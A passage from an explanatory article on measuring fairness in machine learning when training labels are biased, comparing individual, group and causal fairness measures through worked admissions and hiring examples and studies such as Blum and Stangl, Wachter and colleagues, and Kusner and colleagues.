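Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, asked 234 participants directly about fairness. The participants saw 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland with similar criminal histories. In each pair, a model had classified one person as low risk and the other as high risk, and participants judged whether the difference was fair. Some saw only the criminal histories, while others also saw the defendants' race, age or sex. If showing a feature made people more willing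 to accept different predictions, Nguyen and colleagues would take this as a reason to leave that feature out of the metric.

| Information shown | Judged the different predictions fair |
|---|---|
| Criminal history only | 54.0% |
| Criminal history and race | 55.9% |
| Criminal history and age | 58.5% |
| Criminal history and sex | 54.2% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a similarity metric should consider age and sex but ignore race. They include sex partly because showing it didn't significantly change people's judgments, but showing race didn't either. The argument for treating race differently is legal and moral. US courts examine racial classifications most strictly, and almost everyone would object if two defendants who differed only in race received opposite predictions.

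The first row of the table is also awkward for defenders of individual fairness. In more than half the judgments, participants accepted opposite predictions for people the researchers considered highly similar. Either participants thought small differences in criminal history mattered more than the researchers did, or they do not fully share the principle that similar people should be treated similarly.

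### When the judges share a bias

Fleisher's objection to human arbiters is that combining many opinions removes only errors that differ from person to person. Psychological research suggests that people also have biases they are unaware of, and many people may share the same ones. Suppose several judges estimate the skill of a B whose true skill is 60. Each judge makes an independent random error with a standard deviation of 15 points, and all of them trust the entrance test, which makes their estimates 10 points too low on average. If n judges average their estimates, the typical error (the root mean square) is

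√(10² + 15²/n).

| Judges | Random error in the average | Shared bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 10 | 18.0 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 10 | 11.2 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 10 | 10.1 |
| 900 | 0.5 | 10 | 10.0 |

With 900 judges, the average estimate is very precise but close to 50 instead of 60. The panel would put this B about 1/3 away from an equally skilled A, just as the uncorrected scores do. The methods of Olson et al. and Kim et al. can have the same problem, because both rely on errors cancelling out over many answers.

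Ilvento discusses implicit bias in metric learning, though Fleisher knew of no work on metric learning that explicitly considered it. Ilvento proposes asking arbiters whether a sensitive feature should affect a judgment. If they say no, other arbiters judge the same case with that feature removed or changed, and a different answer indicates a possible bias. This could detect an arbiter who marks people down for their race, but not the bias in the table, because arbiters who trust a faulty test would give the same answer whether or not they knew the applicant's group.

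Choosing varied arbiters is more promising. Ilvento suggests including people with expertise in different groups, and treats disagreement between arbiters as useful information. For small disagreements, the method can use the smallest distance that any arbiter gives. If A and B are equally skilled but the test underestimates one of them, nine arbiters might put them 1/3 apart while a tenth, who knows about the test's error, puts them at zero. The smallest distance is then the correct one. But the same rule would let one careless arbiter force the college to treat two very different applicants alike, so someone still has to decide which arbiter to believe.

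Fleisher suggests combining the learned metric with group measures, which can reveal a bias that appears only in the totals. In the example, admission rates would differ by group even though every comparison between individuals looked acceptable.

### Deciding what should count as similar

Fleisher's next objection applies even to perfectly unbiased judges. Besides the university that adds points to Black applicants' scores, he describes one whose system learns from past decisions to prefer white applicants. The system accurately selects successful students, because racism at the university and in the job market makes success harder for Black students. Each university can satisfy the Lipschitz condition by choosing a metric that counts race as a relevant difference. Distinguishing the two requires a moral judgment that the idea of similarity does not supply.

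Philosophers and legal scholars have long pointed out that the rule of treating like cases alike offers little guidance until somebody decides which cases are alike. Fleisher concludes that individual fairness cannot define fairness, because people must already know what is fair to choose the metric. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, for example, participants' answers did not settle whether race should count, so the researchers had to argue that it should.

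Defenders can accept this objection and still find the measure useful. Once people have made the moral judgments, a metric combines them, and the Lipschitz condition checks whether a classifier is consistent with them across thousands of cases. Fleisher calls this reply promising. Mukherjee and colleagues add that people often agree more than they disagree about what is fair, so a metric can at least address the biases that everyone recognises. The objection is therefore stronger against individual fairness as a definition of fairness than as a measure of it. The measure's usefulness depends on whether the people who choose the metric recognise the bias in their data.

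### Values without a common scale

Fleisher also argues that for some decisions no accurate metric exists. In one example, two college applicants, Bridget and Claire, have the same grades and both scored 1300 on the SAT. Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions. The admissions committee can't decide between them. It then learns that Claire has retaken the test and scored 1320, but it still can't decide. If the two had been equal at first, the extra 20 points should have decided it in Claire's favor. Fleisher infers that some of the committee's values, such as community and intellectual achievement, have no common scale.

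To show the consequence for a metric, he adds an ideal applicant, Alice. If the committee's indecision means that Bridget and Claire are equally far from the ideal, both before and after the retake, then

d(Alice, Bridget) = d(Alice, Claire) and d(Alice, Bridget) = d(Alice, Claire with 1320).

But Claire's improvement also means that d(Alice, Claire with 1320) < d(Alice, Claire). No set of numbers can satisfy all three statements.

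A defender can reject the step from indecision to equal distance, since the example itself suggests that being unable to choose between two people differs from judging them equal. The Lipschitz condition also does not require a ranking. A metric could put Bridget 0.05 from Claire both before and after the retake, and put the two versions of Claire 0.01 apart. These distances are consistent with one another and fit the sensible judgment that both applicants should have similar chances. But the defender still has to explain why the distance should be 0.05 and not 0.15, when nothing determines how much volunteering is worth relative to science prizes.

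This problem would exist even if the data contained no bias, so it limits where individual fairness can be used but doesn't specifically support the case about biased training data. Fleisher considers replacing the metric with a partial ranking of who is similar to whom, but this would protect people less because the ranking ignores how much they differ.

He still recommends using individual fairness, alongside group measures, for tasks where a reasonable metric exists. In his view, a clear violation is evidence that decisions are unfair, and passing the test is some evidence that they are fair, though other findings can override it.

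### What a correction requires

The 10-point correction worked because it was the right size and in the right direction. The table shows what happens when the college adds a different number of points to the Bs' scores and keeps the cutoff at 60.

| Points added to Bs' scores | Distance between an equally skilled A and B | Bs admitted (60 are qualified) | Consistency under the college's metric |
|---|---|---|---|
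| −10 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 40 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 60 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 0.17 | 80 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 100 | 1.0 |

A correction of half the right size removes half the distance, so a rough estimate of the bias is better than none, but a correction in the wrong direction doubles the distance. The consistency score is perfect in every row, so the college cannot use it to choose between the corrections.

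The labels can reveal bias in the test only if the college has some reason beyond the data to trust them. Suppose the records include each person's group and whether they were labeled qualified, and that As are labeled qualified from a score of 60 and Bs from a score of 50. This suggests that the test scores Bs 10 points too low, in which case the college should add 10 points to their scores. But the same records would result if the test were accurate, the Bs were 10 points less skilled, and whoever wrote the labels had applied a lower standard to them, in which case the college should not adjust the scores.

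That reason has to come from outside the training data. For pulse oximeters, it came from blood samples, and for the health-care algorithm, from counts of chronic illnesses in medical records. A causal model of how the data arose can also supply a metric if its assumptions are correct.

There is no direct measurement, like a blood sample, to check SAT scores against. If the aim is to predict college grades, studies of those grades give little support for a 150-point correction. A college that wants to measure potential could still defend the correction, but it would need evidence of how much unequal schooling had lowered both the scores and the grades.

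## When group measures correct the bias and when they inherit it

A college that does not know how many points to add to the Bs' scores can instead admit the same share of each group, whatever the size of the test's error. This is much of the appeal of group measures for critics of individual fairness. Group measures also need no similarity metric and can expose gaps that comparisons between individuals miss. However, demographic parity rests on the assumption that equal rates of positive decisions are the right result, while equal opportunity and equalised odds are calculated from labels that may be biased.

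### Group measures in the hiring example

In the hiring example, recruiters hired all 50 qualified As but only 20 of the 50 qualified Bs, and a classifier trained on their decisions hires no Bs. The table compares the recruiters and the classifier with a fair employer who hires everyone qualified. Where a cell has two figures, the As' rate comes first.

| | Recruiters | Biased classifier | Fair employer |
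|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring rate | 50%, 20% | 50%, 0% | 50%, 50% |
| True positive rate, recorded labels | 100%, 100% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| False positive rate, recorded labels | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 37.5% |
| Accuracy, recorded labels | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| True positive rate, true labels | 100%, 40% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| Accuracy, true labels | 85% | 75% | 100% |

Demographic parity ranks the three correctly, with a gap of 50 percentage points for the classifier, 30 for the recruiters and none for the fair employer. It does not use the labels, so the 30 wrong ones cannot affect it.

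The classifier also fails equal opportunity, and the fair employer satisfies it, even on the recorded labels. But the recruiters satisfy it too, because their decisions are the labels, so the 30 qualified Bs they rejected are not counted among the people who deserved a job.

When measured on the recorded labels, equalised odds wrongly favours the recruiters over the fair employer. The recruiters satisfy it, but the fair employer fails because it hires 30 of the 80 Bs with a negative label, a false positive rate of 37.5%. All 30 are qualified people whom the recruiters turned away. The fair employer also has the lowest accuracy on the recorded labels, so a firm that chose by accuracy would prefer the biased classifier.

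Equal calibration, another group measure, requires a score to mean the same thing in every group. For example, 40% of the people in each group with a score of 0.4 should have a positive label. If the firm uses the recorded hiring rates as scores, qualified Bs get 0.4, and 40% of them have a positive label. The scores are perfectly calibrated for both groups, even though all those Bs are qualified. The health-care algorithm had the same problem. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients but understated Black patients' needs.

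### The assumption that groups are equal

Demographic parity gave the right answer because half of each group was qualified. Friedler and colleagues turn this condition into an axiom called "we're all equal", under which any two groups are within a small distance ε of each other in construct space, the space of qualities that matter for the decision.

They prove that if the axiom holds, a rule that gives groups similar decisions is non-discriminatory. Discrimination here means group skew between construct space and the decisions. Suppose the rule keeps the groups' decisions within ε′ of each other. The distance between two groups is then at most ε before the decision and at most ε′ after it, so it cannot change by more than the larger of the two. The small random shift that Friedler and colleagues give each person keeps the change within groups from falling below some value δ. The skew is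 the ratio of these two changes, so it is at most

max(ε, ε′) / δ.

With ε at 0.02, ε′ at 0.01 and δ at 0.1, the limit is 0.2.

The proof assumes nothing about how the qualities are measured, so it holds however biased a test is against one group. In the entrance test example, where the groups are equally skilled, a college that admits the 60 highest scorers from each group makes no mistakes, even if it doesn't know that the test scores the Bs 10 points too low.

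The guarantee covers only groups. Group skew compares the overall pattern of a group's qualities with that of the decisions about its members, so it would be the same even if the college admitted the 60 weakest Bs.

Friedler and colleagues also show that if the axiom is false and one group really is more skilled, treating the groups equally gives some of that group's members worse decisions than less skilled members of the other group. The table varies the entrance test example. In each row, the college wants to admit everyone with a true skill of at least 60, and the 100 Bs are less skilled than the As by the amount in the first column. The college either applies a cutoff score of 60 to everyone or admits the top 60 scorers from each group.

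| Real difference in skill | Error in the Bs' scores | Mistakes with one cutoff | Mistakes with equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 points low | 40 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 points low | 40 | 20 |
| 10 | 5 points low | 20 | 40 |
| 10 | None | 0 | 40 |

A single cutoff leaves the test's error uncorrected, while equalizing rates removes the real difference along with the error. In these examples, equal rates cause fewer mistakes when the real difference is smaller than the error. Demographic parity can therefore improve decisions even if "we're all equal" is false, and make them worse even if the test is biased.

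Friedler and colleagues allow another reading of the axiom, in which the groups may differ but the college should treat them as equal. A college might believe that all of the difference in skill comes from worse schools, for which applicants are not responsible. On that reading, admitting a B with a skill of 55 is not a mistake. The axiom is then a moral view, which more accurate measurements of skill could not refute.

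### When equal opportunity recovers the right decisions

Equal opportunity can help correct for biased training data as well as detect a biased classifier. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) study a developer who looks for the classifier with the fewest errors on biased data, subject to equal opportunity. The data omits some qualified members of group B, labels some of them negative, or does both. Under certain conditions, the developer finds the classifier that would have been most accurate on unbiased data.

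The hiring example shows how this works. Suppose the firm must hire the same share, t, of the people with a positive label in each group. Qualified Bs with positive and negative labels look identical to the classifier, so it has to hire a share t of all of them. The number of disagreements with the recorded labels is

50(1 − t) + 20(1 − t) + 30t = 70 − 40t.

The first term counts the qualified As whom the firm rejects, and the others count the Bs for whom the firm's decision contradicts the label. The total is lowest when t is 1, so the firm hires everyone qualified. Without the constraint, it would have rejected all the Bs to make 10 fewer errors, but under the constraint it would also have to reject the 50 qualified As.

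Blum and Stangl require group A to be large enough and the labels not too noisy. If there were only 5 qualified As, the firm's total errors would be 25 + 5t, which is lowest when it hires nobody. Equal opportunity would hold, but the bias against the Bs would also keep the qualified As from being hired.

The same paper reports that equalised odds and demographic parity do not recover the best classifier under such broad conditions. In the hiring example, if the firm hires every qualified B, its false positive rate for Bs on the recorded labels is 37.5%, and equalised odds requires the same rate for As. The most accurate rule that satisfies this constraint hires everyone qualified and also about 19 of the 50 unqualified As, chosen by lottery.

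Demographic parity recovers the fair decisions in that example, but it can fail when people are missing from the data. Suppose all the labels are correct, but the records include only 10 of the 50 qualified Bs and all 50 unqualified ones. The most accurate rule with equal hiring rates then hires half of each group in the records. Of the 60 Bs, it hires all 10 who are qualified and 20 who are not. When the firm applies the rule to the full population, it hires 50 As and 70 Bs, so demographic parity no longer holds. Equal opportunity avoids this problem because it compares only qualified people, and the 10 qualified Bs in the records can represent the 40 who are missing.

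That holds only if people are missing or mislabelled at random. Suppose the 20 qualified Bs whom the recruiters hired had all attended a prestigious university, the 30 they rejected had not, and the classifier's data include where people studied. The classifier can then select the 50 qualified As and only those 20 Bs. This matches every recorded label and satisfies equal opportunity, but it leaves the recruiters' bias intact.

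Sharma (2023) notes in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* that the original result covers a stylised distribution with independent random label errors. The paper extends the result to any distribution and any class of classifiers, provided that the most accurate classifier in the class is fair and what Sharma calls robust, and that the bias stays within certain limits. A developer with only biased data cannot easily check whether the best classifier on unbiased data would be fair.

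### An experiment with known clean labels

Researchers can rarely compare a group measure on biased labels with the same measure on correct ones. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison by deliberately adding errors to good labels. Segmentation models mark which parts of an image belong to an object, and their training labels are outlines of that object. In a dataset of 30,000 face images, the researchers left the men's outlines unchanged and shrank a growing share of the women's. They scored the model by dividing the area shared by its prediction and an outline by the total area the two cover.

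| Women's outlines shrunk | Gap between men and women, biased labels | Gap, clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 10.0 points | 17.0 points |

Someone with only the biased labels would have concluded that the model was becoming fairer, even though the real gap had tripled. As more of the women's labels become wrong in the same way, a model that makes the same mistake matches those labels more often.

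Parikh and colleagues then tried to close the gap with penalties calculated from pixels and based on demographic parity and equalised odds. They compared these with their own method, which learns each group's outlining style and applies the cleaner group's style to everyone. The table shows the gap between groups, in percentage points, in overlap with the reference outlines.

| Method | Faces (half the women's outlines shrunk) | Cells | Skin lesions |
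|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.5 | 4.4 | 19.6 |
| Demographic parity penalty | 5.6 | 3.4 | 13.6 |
| Equalised odds penalty | 5.7 | 3.6 | 13.9 |
| Cleaner group's style | 0.5 | 3.6 | 6.7 |

The penalties didn't narrow the gap for faces but narrowed it somewhat in the other two datasets. The researchers' own method did much better on faces and skin lesions, but it requires knowing which group has the better labels. They also tested choosing that group automatically by picking the one the model learns more easily, but they caution that a group can be easy to learn for reasons unrelated to its labels. Predicting outlines also differs from making decisions about people, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to hiring or lending.

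The same paper proposes a way to look for biased labels without clean ones. It flags labels that contradict the confident predictions of a model that was not trained on the image in question. When half the women's outlines were shrunk, the rate of suspected errors for women was 15.0%, up from 3.1% before any were shrunk, while the rate for men stayed around 3%. The signal weakened when all the women's outlines were wrong, because the model had learned the error.

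A similar audit of the hiring records could miss the bias altogether. A model trained on them would give a qualified B only a 60% chance of being rejected by the recruiters. The method's threshold for each label is the model's average confidence in that label among people who have it. The thresholds would be about 91% for rejections and 83% for hires, so the method would flag no labels.

### Measures that a copy of the past always passes

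Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, test whether a measure can detect bias in the labels by imagining a classifier that reproduces every label in the data exactly. They call a measure bias preserving if this classifier is certain to satisfy it, and bias transforming otherwise.

The recruiters' own decisions are such a copy in the hiring example. They satisfy equal opportunity, equalised odds and equal calibration, which are bias preserving, but fail demographic parity, which is bias transforming. Wachter and colleagues applied the test to 20 definitions of fairness from a 2018 survey and classified 13 as bias preserving. Two of these, including a version of the flip test, qualify only if perfect predictions are possible without using the protected attribute.

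They class the Lipschitz condition as bias transforming, along with counterfactual fairness and other causal measures. This seems to count against the critics' case. Individual fairness does better than equal opportunity on their test, because a perfect copy of biased decisions can violate individual fairness. The recruiters treated identical qualified Bs differently, which is why their consistency score was below 1.0.

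But the test shows only that a measure does not approve every copy of the labels, so a measure that passes can still approve a copy of biased labels. If the recruiters had rejected all 50 qualified Bs, a perfect copy of their decisions would have had a consistency score of 1.0 under a metric that included neighbourhood. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the bias-transforming measures are a mixed category and that each raises its own questions. For the Lipschitz condition, the question is which metric to use.

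The classification also fits Blum and Stangl's result. A classifier that knows which university people attended can copy the recruiters' decisions perfectly. When the errors are random, the features don't show which Bs have wrong labels, so no classifier can reproduce them all. Equal opportunity can then push the classifier towards the fair decisions, even though a perfect copy, if one were possible, would satisfy it.

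Wachter and colleagues recommend conditional demographic disparity, which compares groups' rates of positive decisions after taking account of a chosen factor, such as salary or length of employment. If the firm in the hiring example chooses qualification, the measure shows that the classifier hires all the qualified As and none of the qualified Bs. Now suppose that neighbourhood matches group for 90% of applicants, and that the classifier hires every qualified applicant in the north and none in the south, whichever group they belong to. If the firm also chooses neighbourhood as a factor, the disparity disappears. The choice of factors can therefore hide bias, just as the choice of similarity metric can. Wachter and colleagues warn that developers may choose factors that favour themselves, and want developers to publish their choices so that others can challenge them.

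Bias-preserving measures are also harder to check in practice. A bank can check demographic parity as soon as it has made its decisions, but to check equalised odds it would also need repayment outcomes for the applicants it refused, which it does not have.

### The argument from EU law

Wachter and colleagues base their preference for bias-transforming measures on European Union law. They distinguish formal equality, which applies the same rules to everyone, from substantive equality, which also requires removing the obstacles that some groups face. In their reading, EU non-discrimination law aims at substantive equality, so a measure that accepts past inequality as its starting point fits poorly with the law's purpose.

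The legal argument concerns indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A claimant must first present enough evidence of the disadvantage to require an answer. Wachter and colleagues argue that this evidence is easier to provide if the employer's system is accurate and satisfies a bias-preserving measure, because the system will often repeat the bias in its training data. The claimant could then rely on evidence of past inequality in that kind of decision. The employer would have to show that the system served a legitimate aim and was necessary and proportionate. A practice is not necessary if a less harmful alternative exists, and a system built around a bias-transforming measure might be one.

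Wachter and colleagues illustrate the danger with the algorithm that replaced A-level exams in England in 2020. It adjusted students' grades to match their schools' past results. Strong students at schools with weak results got lower grades than they deserved, which disproportionately affected ethnic minority and poorer students. After a public outcry, grades went up to the levels teachers had predicted. They point out that this change fixed the technical fault but not the unequal schooling behind the past results.

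The argument is a prediction about how courts would reason. Wachter and colleagues concede that EU law imposes no clear general duty to dismantle inequality, and that courts do not expect perfect demographic parity. The argument is also weaker against a system that meets a bias-preserving measure without reproducing the old disparity, such as the fair employer in the hiring example, who satisfies equal opportunity on the recorded labels and hires both groups at the same rate.

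Wachter and colleagues do not recommend demographic parity everywhere. If a lender enforced it without considering people's ability to repay, more members of a disadvantaged group could go bankrupt. They accept both kinds of measure for diagnosing problems, and bias-preserving measures for making decisions where the existing inequality is justified or the law seeks only formal equality.

### Arbitrary selection, coarse groups and protected data

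Demographic parity would still allow the firm to hire the 50 qualified As and pick 50 Bs by lottery. But on average only half of the 20 Bs with a positive label would then get a job, so equal opportunity would fail by 50 percentage points. Even with the biased labels, the lottery, the recruiters and the biased classifier each fail at least one of the two measures. The fair employer passes both, although an employer who hired nobody would also pass.

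Friedler and colleagues respond similarly to Dwork and colleagues' example of an employer who deliberately interviews weak minority candidates. The discrimination is visible if an auditor applies demographic parity to the final hiring decisions instead of the interviews.

Group measures can also miss unfairness within the groups they compare. Suppose an employer has 50 applicants from each of four groups, white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and hires only the white men and Black women. Half of each race and half of each sex get a job, so the employer passes separate tests for race and sex while rejecting every Black man and white woman. Binns notes that researchers have responded by testing many combinations of characteristics, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, so a dataset of 1,000 people could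 not include one person from each.

Calculating a group measure also requires data on protected attributes, which organisations may not have. Benítez-Peña and colleagues regard this as a significant obstacle, because most methods that combine individual and group fairness assume complete data on protected attributes during training. Wachter and colleagues argue that organisations need such data to detect discrimination, but they take privacy objections to collecting it seriously because governments have used such data to persecute minorities.

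Using protected attributes to make decisions also raises a legal difficulty. A college that admits the top 60 scorers from each group has to know each applicant's group, and Friedler and colleagues note that basing decisions on group membership is often considered unacceptable and is sometimes illegal. According to Wachter and colleagues, EU law allows some measures that favour disadvantaged groups, within limits. They also suggest changes that do not use group membership in individual decisions, such as giving less weight to career breaks. In the hiring example, the firm could remove neighbourhood from the data and would then need group data only to check the result.

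Testing for disparities can carry legal risks. In the United States, where intent matters for some discrimination claims, Wachter and colleagues warn that finding a disparity and failing to act on it could count as evidence of intent. Intent does not matter for discrimination claims in the EU, so an organisation there gains nothing by remaining ignorant of a disparity.

### Whether individual and group fairness conflict

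Binns argues that individual and group fairness, which researchers often present as rival principles, can express the same one. Researchers usually justify individual fairness by consistency, or treating like cases alike, and group fairness by egalitarianism. One form of egalitarianism holds that people should not be worse off because of bad luck, and a similarity metric can include this idea. For example, if two applicants have the same exam score, the metric could treat the one who took the exam in a second language as more qualified.

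Binns also rejects the idea that only individual fairness treats people as individuals. A classifier that satisfies individual fairness still gives everyone with the same features the same result, based on what happened to similar people in the past. In this sense, these people form a very small group.

In Binns's view, the important choice is between explanations of the disparity in the data. Each explanation has a matching measure in both families.

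| Assumed cause of the disparity | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Similarity metric on unadjusted data | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Similarity metric adjusted for group | Demographic parity |

For example, a bank might find that women have a worse repayment record than men because its clerks gave men more time to pay. It could adjust the women's records before comparing individuals, or it could require equal approval rates. Either way, a man might complain that he had lost a loan to a less qualified woman, and the bank would answer that the extra time had made men's records look better than women's.

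Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe a mathematical conflict that seems to contradict Binns. Suppose a model's predictions differ by group and a developer adjusts them to remove the difference. The adjustment must depend on group, so two people with the same original prediction can receive different adjusted predictions. This violates the Lipschitz condition, because the distance between them is zero but their treatment differs.

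The conflict between group and individual fairness depends on the metric used to compare applicants. When the college admits the top 60 scorers from each group, it rejects an applicant from group A who scored 55 and admits one from group B with the same score. Their raw scores are identical, but the group B applicant's corrected score is 65, so there is no reason to treat them alike. This supports Binns, but only because the groups are equally skilled.

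Suppose the Bs are really 5 points less skilled and the test lowers their scores by another 10. Equal admission rates then require the college to reject As with a true skill of 55 and admit Bs with the same skill, so demographic parity conflicts with individual fairness even if the metric is perfect. Binns's examples are the extremes, where most of the disparity is either unjust or due to choice. In between, a college can adjust a metric by 10 points and leave the other 5 alone, whereas demographic parity requires equal rates whatever the cause of the gap. Demographic parity is easier to implement, as Binns acknowledges, because the college does not have to estimate the test's error.

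### Methods that combine the two

Benítez-Peña and colleagues reviewed 16 works that address both kinds of fairness. The most common approach is to train a classifier to minimise a sum such as

prediction error + λ_G × group penalty + λ_I × individual penalty,

where the developer chooses the weights λ_G and λ_I. In the hiring example, suppose the group penalty is the gap in hiring rates and the individual penalty is one minus the consistency score. The biased classifier has an error of 0.10 on the recorded labels and a group penalty of 0.50. The fair employer has an error of 0.15 and no penalties.

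If the metric includes neighbourhood, the biased classifier's individual penalty is zero, and no value of λ_I makes the fair employer's total lower than the biased classifier's. Only a group penalty with λ_G above 0.1 can do that. If the metric uses qualification alone, the biased classifier has an individual penalty of 0.25, and a λ_I above 0.2 is enough even without the group penalty. A group penalty can therefore make up for a bad metric here, but it does so because the groups are equally qualified.

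The review finds little guidance on choosing such weights in practice, and public code for only 56% of the works. It also finds that the evaluations rely on a few datasets. Nine of the 16 works use the census data, nine use the German credit data and eight use the COMPAS reoffending data. Most evaluations focus on fairness and on accuracy against the recorded labels.

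## How causal measures handle biased data, and what they assume

Demographic parity closes the gap between two groups whatever caused it. Causal measures start from an account of the causes, so a college can correct for a faulty test without removing a real difference in skill. Part of that account has to come from outside the data, and if the account is wrong, the correction will be too.

### Causal graphs and structural equations

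A causal graph is a diagram with arrows from causes to their effects. In the example of the entrance test that scores group B 10 points too low, arrows run from skill to score, from group to score, and from score to the college's decision. A variable is a descendant of group if a chain of arrows leads from group to it, so the score and the decision are descendants of group and skill is not.

Structural equations add the exact amounts:

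score = skill − 10 × b,

decision = admit if score ≥ 60,

where b is 1 for Bs and 0 for As. Skill is a background variable, which the college cannot observe and which nothing else in the model affects.

### Changing the group and recalculating

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Let G be the protected attribute, X the person's other features, and Ŷ(g) the decision the person would receive if their group were g. Counterfactual fairness requires, for every decision y and every alternative group g′,

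P(Ŷ(g) = y | X = x, G = g) = P(Ŷ(g′) = y | X = x, G = g).

Both sides describe the same person, with features x and actual group g. Probabilities are necessary because the data may not determine the person's hidden qualities exactly.

Checking the condition takes three steps. Suppose a college with a cutoff of 60 rejects an applicant from group B who scored 50. The college first infers the applicant's hidden quality, skill, to be 50 + 10 = 60. It then changes the applicant's group from B to A. Finally, it recalculates everything that depends on group, which gives a score of 60 and an offer of admission. The decision changes, so the cutoff is not counterfactually fair.

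A flip test skips the first and third steps. It changes the group but leaves the score at 50, so the applicant is still rejected and the cutoff passes. As Castelnovo and colleagues explain, this amounts to assuming that the protected attribute has no effect on any other feature, or that all its effects are legitimate. The two tests give opposite verdicts on the two rules the college might use:

| Rule | Decisions that change in a flip test | Decisions that change in a counterfactual test | Bs admitted (60 are qualified) |
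|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff of 60 on the scores | 0 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 20 |
| Cutoff of 60 after adding 10 points to Bs' scores | 80 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 60 |

A measure's name may not show whether it measures counterfactual fairness or is a flip test. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) lists an "Unfairness Score" among the variants of counterfactual fairness, but the score is the result of a flip test because it keeps all other factors fixed.

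Kusner and colleagues prove that a classifier is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that are not descendants of the protected attribute. This leaves a loophole, because a classifier could use the race of an applicant's mother, which the applicant's race does not cause, and still be counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues respond that anyone who treats race as a protected attribute should also protect the causes of race.

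### Blocking only the unfair routes

Sometimes a protected attribute affects a decision in ways that seem acceptable. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a smaller share of women than men, and women tended to apply for more competitive courses. Kusner and colleagues suggest that if the choice of course is the applicant's own, the university may consider it even though gender influences it. Path-specific fairness allows this. It requires the decision to stay the same only when the protected attribute's effects change along causal paths that somebody has judged unfair.

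*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from college admissions. Race affects applicants' educational opportunities. These opportunities affect test scores both through applicants' preparation for college and directly, for instance through access to test coaching. A college might accept racial differences in scores that come through preparation but remove those that come directly from opportunities. To do so, it recalculates each applicant's score with the opportunities they would have had as a member of another race, but with their actual preparation.

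Suppose that having fewer opportunities lowers the Bs' skill by 5 points, and the test lowers their scores by another 10. Full counterfactual fairness corrects for both effects, so the college adds 15 points and admits 60 Bs. If the college accepts the effect on skill and corrects for only the test's error, it adds 10 points and admits 40. The causal model separates the two effects, but the college still has to decide which of them is unfair.

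*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) shows that an acceptable link in the causal graph can pass on unfairness from an earlier link. For example, if a biased grade determines which advanced course a student may take, a college that considers the course in admissions also bases its decision partly on the biased grade.

### A metric from a causal model

The counterfactual test also supplies a similarity metric, because a person and their counterfactual self should be at distance zero. In the entrance test example, the distance between any two applicants becomes

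d(x, y) = | recovered skill of x − recovered skill of y | / 30,

the same metric that the college would get by adding 10 points to the Bs' scores. The choice between individual fairness and counterfactual fairness is therefore partly a choice of where the metric comes from. Human judges could supply the distances, or a causal model could, and either source may be wrong about the test.

The two requirements still differ. Under this metric, any rule that satisfies the Lipschitz condition is counterfactually fair, because it must give a person and their counterfactual self the same chances. But a cutoff of 60 on recovered skill is counterfactually fair and still violates the Lipschitz condition, since it accepts people with a skill of 60 and rejects people with a skill of 55. Counterfactual fairness avoids the conflict between yes-or-no decisions and the Lipschitz condition, but it also permits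 strange rules. A college could admit everyone with a skill of 50 and reject everyone with a skill of 70, as long as it did the same in both groups.

*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) combines the two ideas by comparing decisions for people similar to a complainant with decisions for people similar to the complainant's counterfactual self. This can reveal a disadvantage that counterfactual fairness misses. An applicant from group B who scored 45 would have scored 55 in group A, and with the uncorrected cutoff the college would have rejected them either way. But the college rejects everyone within 5 points of 45, while it admits a third of those within 5 points of 55. Being in group B put this applicant further from admission, although it did not change the decision.

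### When the assumed error is wrong

The correction worked because the college knew that the test reads 10 points low. Suppose instead that it reads only 5 points low, and that the Bs who apply are 5 points less skilled than the As because the strongest Bs apply elsewhere, but the college still assumes an error of 10 points.

| What is true | Bs' skill levels | Bs' scores | Qualified Bs | Bs admitted after adding 10 points |
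|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test reads 10 points low, groups equally skilled | 50 to 70 | 40 to 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Test reads 5 points low, Bs 5 points less skilled | 45 to 65 | 40 to 60 | 40 | 60 |

In the second case, the college admits 20 Bs with a skill of 55 and rejects equally skilled As. The scores are identical in both cases, so the college cannot discover its mistake from them, however many applicants it tests. A counterfactual test would not help either, because the college would recalculate the scores with the same wrong equation and find that no decisions change.

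Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that structural equations generally cannot be disproved, even with experiments, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data. Suppose an employer receives 200 similar applications, with a man's name on a random half and a woman's name on the rest, and interviews 50 applicants from each half. The name may have made no difference to anyone, or every applicant may have been one who would have got the opposite result under the other name. Both possibilities produce the same interview rates, so the experiment cannot show whether the employer was counterfactually fair or unfair to every applicant.

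Defenders reply that other measures also depend on assumptions, and that a causal model at least makes them explicit. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) argues this. Kusner and colleagues recommend treating the models as provisional, and mention a method for making a classifier approximately fair under several competing models at once. Requiring exact fairness under all of them can be too strict. If the test might read either 5 or 10 points low for Bs, a B who scored 50 must get the same decision as an A who scored 55 and an A who scored 60. By the same reasoning, an A who scored 60 must get the same decision as an A who scored 65, and so on, until the college has to give every applicant the same decision.

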